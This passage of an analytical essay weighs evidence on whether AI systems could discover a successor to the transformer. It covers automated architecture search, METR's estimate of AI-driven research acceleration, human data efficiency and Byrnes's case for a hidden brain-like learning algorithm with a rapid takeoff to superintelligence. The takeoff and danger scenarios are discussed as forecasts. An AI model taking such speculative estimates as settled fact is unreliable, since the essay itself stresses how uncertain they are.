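ASI-Arch's 76 percent success rate was measured against a much easier standard than the two successes in 19 that Zhao and colleagues found for human proposals. Success was rarer where the starting point was stronger. On ImageNet, a large and difficult image dataset, Safdar and Saadeldin's agent gained only a quarter of a point in 18 attempts. Some settings that had helped on the first images hurt performance when the agent moved to a larger network and harder images, and it didn't recheck them until someone told it to.

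AI systems can already find small improvements quickly and cheaply, and some of these still help in larger models. No published work yet shows an AI system finding a new architecture with an advantage like the transformer's. This is weak evidence that AI systems can't find one, because the searches used small models, short runs and limited budgets, and most allowed changes to only part of the network. A design whose advantage grows with compute might show little benefit in a ten-minute test.

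### What leading laboratories report

The largest AI companies have far more compute and stronger models than the academic groups, and they keep most of their methods secret. The best public evidence about them concerns their overall pace of progress. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data that Anthropic shared, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate in detail.

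Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI was writing most of its production code. An internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed one model's above-trend result, that of Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organizational investment. But in an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. He may have meant newer models than the October report covered, or counted help that hadn't changed the overall trend. The October report is the better evidence because it rests on measurements.

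Even if every leading company is now progressing twice as fast, they aren't necessarily finding better architectures faster. AI could speed up progress by writing code, producing training data, running more experiments or improving post-training. Suppose that better methods of all kinds are worth a tenfold increase in compute each year, as Epoch AI guesses, and that the core learning method contributes a factor of 1.3, as Byrnes estimates. On a logarithmic scale, the core method then accounts for 11 percent of the progress (ln 1.3 / ln 10 ≈ 0.11). If AI doubled the speed of everything else and did nothing for the core method, overall progress would be 1.89 times as fast, which would be hard to distinguish from METR's estimate. If AI doubled only the speed of improvements to the core method, overall progress would be 1.11 times as fast, and an outside evaluator could easily miss the change.

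The 1.89-fold case is also more likely at present, because testing a new architecture takes far more compute than testing a faster piece of code. To measure architectural discovery directly, a company would have to retrain its older and newer designs on the same data at several levels of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did with small models. No leading company has published such a comparison for its best systems.

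## Is a much better architecture still to be found?

AI systems that search for architectures have mostly found variants of designs that already worked. The human brain is the main reason to think a much better architecture exists, because it learns language from a tiny fraction of the text that a leading model needs.

### How large is the gap?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel compares how much data people and AI models need to learn. Someone who takes in about 2,000 words an hour will have met roughly 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of word fragments. If the range is 10 to 100 trillion, models need 50,000 to 500,000 times as much text as a person. The gap in driving is smaller. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and Patel estimates that self-driving companies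 have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if the teenager's previous 16 years also count as training.

Children also see, hear and touch things, which Patel estimates brings their total to tens or hundreds of billions of fragments. That would shrink the gap to roughly a thousandfold. But blind people miss most of that data and are just as intelligent, so its volume can't be what makes people intelligent. He adds that deaf people who only sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, but this example is less convincing because a child in a signing household sees a great deal of language.

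Another possible explanation is size. By Patel's figures, the brain has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), while leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, and larger models learn more from each example. The team that trained Chinchilla fitted a formula that shows how much this could help:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text. If a developer has divided a fixed budget between them in the best way, the size term, A / N^α, is β/α times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term at all, so it could reach the same loss with less text by a factor of

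(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With Chinchilla's values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, the factor is about 8.5. Patel rounds it to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. The factor is larger for models trained on more text than the best balance requires. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion text fragments, the same formula gives about 55, still far below 50,000.

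Some commenters on the Dwarkesh Podcast's page objected to using loss for this. People are much worse than language models at guessing the next word, so a person and a model with equal skill would have very different losses. A model's ability to learn from examples could also improve greatly with only a small fall in loss. One commenter suggested that models may already be better than people at learning a new language from material in the prompt.

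Patel makes a better comparison, between learners who both start with a broad education. A model that has already read most of the internet still needs hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules for each new skill, and it may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. An experienced programmer can learn another programming language with far fewer teachers. So people do learn more efficiently than models, though nobody has a good single number for the difference.

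### What evolution may have supplied

People bring prior knowledge to new tasks. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and his colleagues had adults play a simple video game, then disguised the ladders, monsters and other objects. The time people needed to finish rose from about two minutes to more than twenty. A learning program without prior knowledge of such objects did about as well with most of the disguises as without them. At least in this game, much of people's advantage over the program came from what they already knew, though the experiment didn't separate what they had inherited from what they had learned as children.

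Patel doubts that evolution could have done the equivalent of a model's training, because the genome is too small to hold the results. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, though its three billion letters need only a quarter of that. A leading model takes up terabytes. He thinks evolution supplied something more like good settings and goals for learning. The genome's size rules out inheriting a large store of facts, but a few inherited assumptions about objects, space and other people could still greatly reduce the data a child needs.

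Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, tries to separate the two by comparing older human skills with newer ones. He told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that evolution may well have prepared people for seeing and moving, which mattered to their ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, but can't have prepared them specifically for mathematics or programming. Since people learn those well too, he infers that they simply have a better way of learning. The inference is reasonable, but mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as keeping track of objects and places.

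AI researchers also haven't had much reason to make programs learn from less data. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, pointed out that simulations often supply so much practice that scores can rise without learning becoming more efficient. When researchers did limit practice, efficiency improved quickly. In 2015 a DeepMind program called DQN learned Atari video games by playing each for the equivalent of 38 days. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero did about as well after two hours per game, roughly 500 times less. It learned to predict how the game would respond and used those predictions to plan. Most of its parts came from earlier programs, and it did more calculation for each moment of play. Known ideas and extra compute may also close some of the gap between people and models in how much data they need.

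### Byrnes's missing algorithm

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks known ideas won't be enough. He argues that the brain has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that developers make up for its absence with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

His evidence is the cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers. He regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts with random settings and can learn almost anything. The instructions for building it fit in the genome, and people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and simulations based on them have no practical use. Byrnes concludes that there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has found yet.

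He expects it to need very little compute. He guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could train a human-level AI from scratch, using less than a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. He also thinks that once such a system did anything impressive, making it superintelligent would take zero to thirty person-years of further work, over two years at most.

Byrnes's reason is that language models and brains learn in different ways. Language models imitate human writing, which brings them close to human knowledge quickly but doesn't help them go much further. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess and Go. Byrnes expects that to be hard at first, but he thinks a design that reached human level this way could go well beyond it with little change.

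This argument is the closest current one to Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, but it doesn't depend on an AI redesigning itself. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky put too much weight on self-improvement, because an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already have the crucial insight.

The first commenter on Byrnes's essay replied that a simple core can still take a long time to develop. The essentials of modern language models would fit in a thirty-page guide, but researchers needed many years to find them. The commenter added that the first brain-like AI would probably be a poor one that might need a thousand times as much compute as the brain to match an expert. Somebody with a huge cluster would therefore get useful work from it more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers could also combine it with language models or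 train it on human examples, which would make the change more gradual.

The commenter estimated from AlphaGo Zero's training that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. A company with a large data center could make that jump quickly, but a small team might not be able to. The transformer's history also supports the commenter's view, since the developers with the most hardware got the largest gains from it. Byrnes could still be right if his algorithm needs very little compute from the start.

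### How much does the brain compute?

A learner that needs little data may still need a lot of compute. A person may learn a lot from each sentence because the brain does an enormous amount of computation on it. Byrnes's hardware estimate therefore depends on how much useful calculation the brain does, and estimates of that vary widely. The table uses Moravec's figure of 10¹³ operations per second and two higher ones. For each, it compares the brain's total over 18 years with the compute used to train GPT-4, which Byrnes, citing Epoch AI, puts at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

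| Brain's operations per second | Total over 18 years | Compared with GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5.7 × 10²¹ | About 3,500 times less |
| 10¹⁵ | 5.7 × 10²³ | About 35 times less |
| 10¹⁷ | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | Nearly 3 times more |

Only the lowest figure fits Byrnes's claim of a thousandfold saving. Sutskever sees people as proof that much better learning is possible, but he acknowledges that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make human learning harder to reproduce. If the highest figure is right, an AI could learn as efficiently as a person and still need one of the world's largest computers.

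### A return to research

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that AI had had an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research. He thought that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what AI can do. When people took this to mean that progress would stop, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

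He thinks today's models lack the ability to generalize. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practices for 10,000 hours and one who does nearly as well after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks the models resemble the first. He has ideas about the principle behind human learning but won't discuss them publicly, so outsiders can't judge them.

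Sutskever also thinks finding a major insight takes much less compute than using it. AlexNet needed two graphics chips, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at increasingly large scales, and he agreed. Sutskever still believes his company, which has raised $3 billion, has enough compute to prove its ideas, because larger rivals use much of theirs to serve customers and run many separate projects.

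Some of the people who built today's systems are looking for a successor too. Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, is chief technology officer of the Japanese company Sakana AI, which announced a group for speculative work on other kinds of AI in September 2026. Sakana AI (2026) reports that the group's members have developed an alternative to backpropagation that works in networks with up to 1,000 layers. It adjusts each part of the network using only local information, as the brain presumably does. This might one day let developers spread training across many separate processors. But researchers had trained networks of about 1,000 layers with backpropagation by 2016, so the new method matches the standard one in depth but doesn't surpass it.

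Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, who helped lead the initial training of Google's Gemini models, founded Core Automation. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and Tworek once thought that enough of it would produce human-level AI by 2025. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that he now thinks models lack the ability to keep learning after release. A model can learn from its prompt, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. Developers can retrain it on new material, but that takes a lot of data and can weaken skills it already has. Tworek wants an architecture that specifies how the model should learn from experience as it works.

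Anil also complains that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually no more than about a hundred, so it can do only a limited number of calculation steps before it produces a word. Reasoning models get around this by writing out intermediate steps, which is slow. Anil wants a design that can do more steps without writing them out. So far the founders have a clear list of requirements, but producing an architecture that meets them is much harder.

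### Why the transformer may be hard to replace

The transformer has been the leading language architecture since 2017, even though thousands of researchers want to replace it. Researchers have mostly incorporated rival designs into it, as in the hybrid models that mix linear and ordinary attention. Tworek and Anil say their design need not discard the transformer either, and one of the projects Sakana AI lists among its group's work speeds up transformers.

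Even some ideas proposed as the missing ingredient are already known. Geoffrey Hinton said at an AI summit, according to the software company Workday, that transformers lack "fast weights", connections that change quickly as the brain takes in new information. Linear attention already has something similar, a table of stored products that works like a set of connections the network updates as it processes input. The idea dates from 1991. Hinton may have a better version in mind, but this looks more like a gradual improvement than a completely new principle.

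Language models also kept improving through 2026, and METR estimates that progress at Anthropic sped up. The leading companies could be secretly using a replacement for the transformer, but the best open models are still recognizably transformers. Byrnes said in 2025 that language models would never be able to do things like build a billion-dollar company on their own. That prediction is still unresolved, but the range of work that only people can do has been shrinking.

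None of this rules out a better architecture. As Patel explains, a company can afford to train a very inefficient learner because it pays for the training once and then uses the result in billions of conversations. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* adds that companies have little reason to gamble on a replacement while scaling still works, and predicts that they will try the alternatives already in the literature if it ever stalls. The transformer's long dominance is therefore better evidence that it is good enough to sell than that it is close to the best possible design.

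The essay also estimates the wait for another idea as important as the transformer, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. If T years have passed since the last such idea, the chance of waiting more than another t years is T / (T + t). With T = 9, the chance of a new one is 25 percent within 3 years, 50 percent within 9 and 75 percent within 27. Byrnes's estimate for his brain-like AI is similar, at 5 to 25 years, but the agreement doesn't mean much because he admits that he is guessing and the rule assumes that another idea of this size remains to be found.

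### From a working brain to a few insights

The brain is proof that a physical system can learn very efficiently, but it doesn't follow that a few insights would be enough for engineers to build one.

Byrnes argues that the brain's learning algorithm must be fairly simple because the genome is small. But the genome, at about 750 megabytes, is small only compared with a trained model. If only 1 percent of it described how the brain learns, that would still be 7.5 megabytes, as much as a computer program of nearly 200,000 lines. A design of that length could contain one deep idea and a lot of biological detail needed to implement it, or thousands of separate tricks that all matter. The short evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and people doesn't settle which, because the apes may already have had most of the tricks.

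Experts who take the brain as their model also disagree about what is in it. Byrnes sees one general algorithm in the cortex, though he says it works together with other parts of the brain. Tworek thinks people probably use several kinds of learning, since practicing a kick is so different from understanding a proof. Sutskever suspects emotions play an important part. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. If evolution had to tune many such emotions, engineers might have to rediscover them one at a time, as Hanson would expect.

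Artificial networks may already use some of the brain's principles. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* also treats the brain as a general learner, but notes that some artificial networks develop internal representations similar to those in corresponding parts of the cortex. If these networks do share some of the brain's principles, the part left to find could be smaller than the whole algorithm Byrnes describes.

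We can infer even less from the brain's existence about how long the search will take. One of Patel's readers suggested that matching the brain might require $100 trillion of research. Byrnes explains why nobody has found the algorithm already by arguing that simple ideas can be very hard to find. He lists some that came surprisingly late, such as wheels on suitcases, and points out that researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple, elegant framework.

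### What a discovery would look like

A new design would count as an insight of this kind only if it needed far fewer examples or far less compute than a well-tuned transformer on many kinds of task, without a redesign for each. A fair test would train both on the same data and count all the compute, including any the new design used for simulated practice. Byrnes's scenario requires large savings in both data and compute. A design that needed a thousand times fewer examples but a thousand times more compute for each would be very useful in robotics, where examples are scarce, but it wouldn't help a small team with little hardware, because the total compute would be the same.

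A small laboratory could test whether a new design learns language from as little text as a person does. Training a model with a billion parameters on 200 million word fragments takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 50 minutes on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Even if the new design used a thousand times as much computation per fragment, one chip could finish in five weeks. Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge, in which models train on 100 million words or fewer. Entries have improved on ordinary training, but none has come close to the abilities of a twelve-year-old. This is modest evidence that no easy modification of current methods will close the gap.

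A better design could also perform worse than the transformer at first. Sakana AI expects this of any large departure from current methods, since developers have spent years refining the transformer. Researchers should look at how a new design improves with scale as well as at its first scores. For example, the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM is visible in runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a single modern chip could finish in about four minutes.

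Some insights wouldn't show up this way. A brain-like learner might do very badly on language tests until it had learned to use language. Byrnes expects this, and thinks the crucial system will seem like an obscure research project until shortly before it becomes dangerous. A lack of results therefore does little to refute his view.

Researchers should still be able to detect such a learner early by testing it on other tasks. Patel notes that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Researchers could give one AI twenty unfamiliar machines or games and a few hours of practice with each. If it learned them all as quickly as a person, with no retraining by its developers in between, that would be a strong sign of a new learning method, even if it couldn't yet write a sentence.
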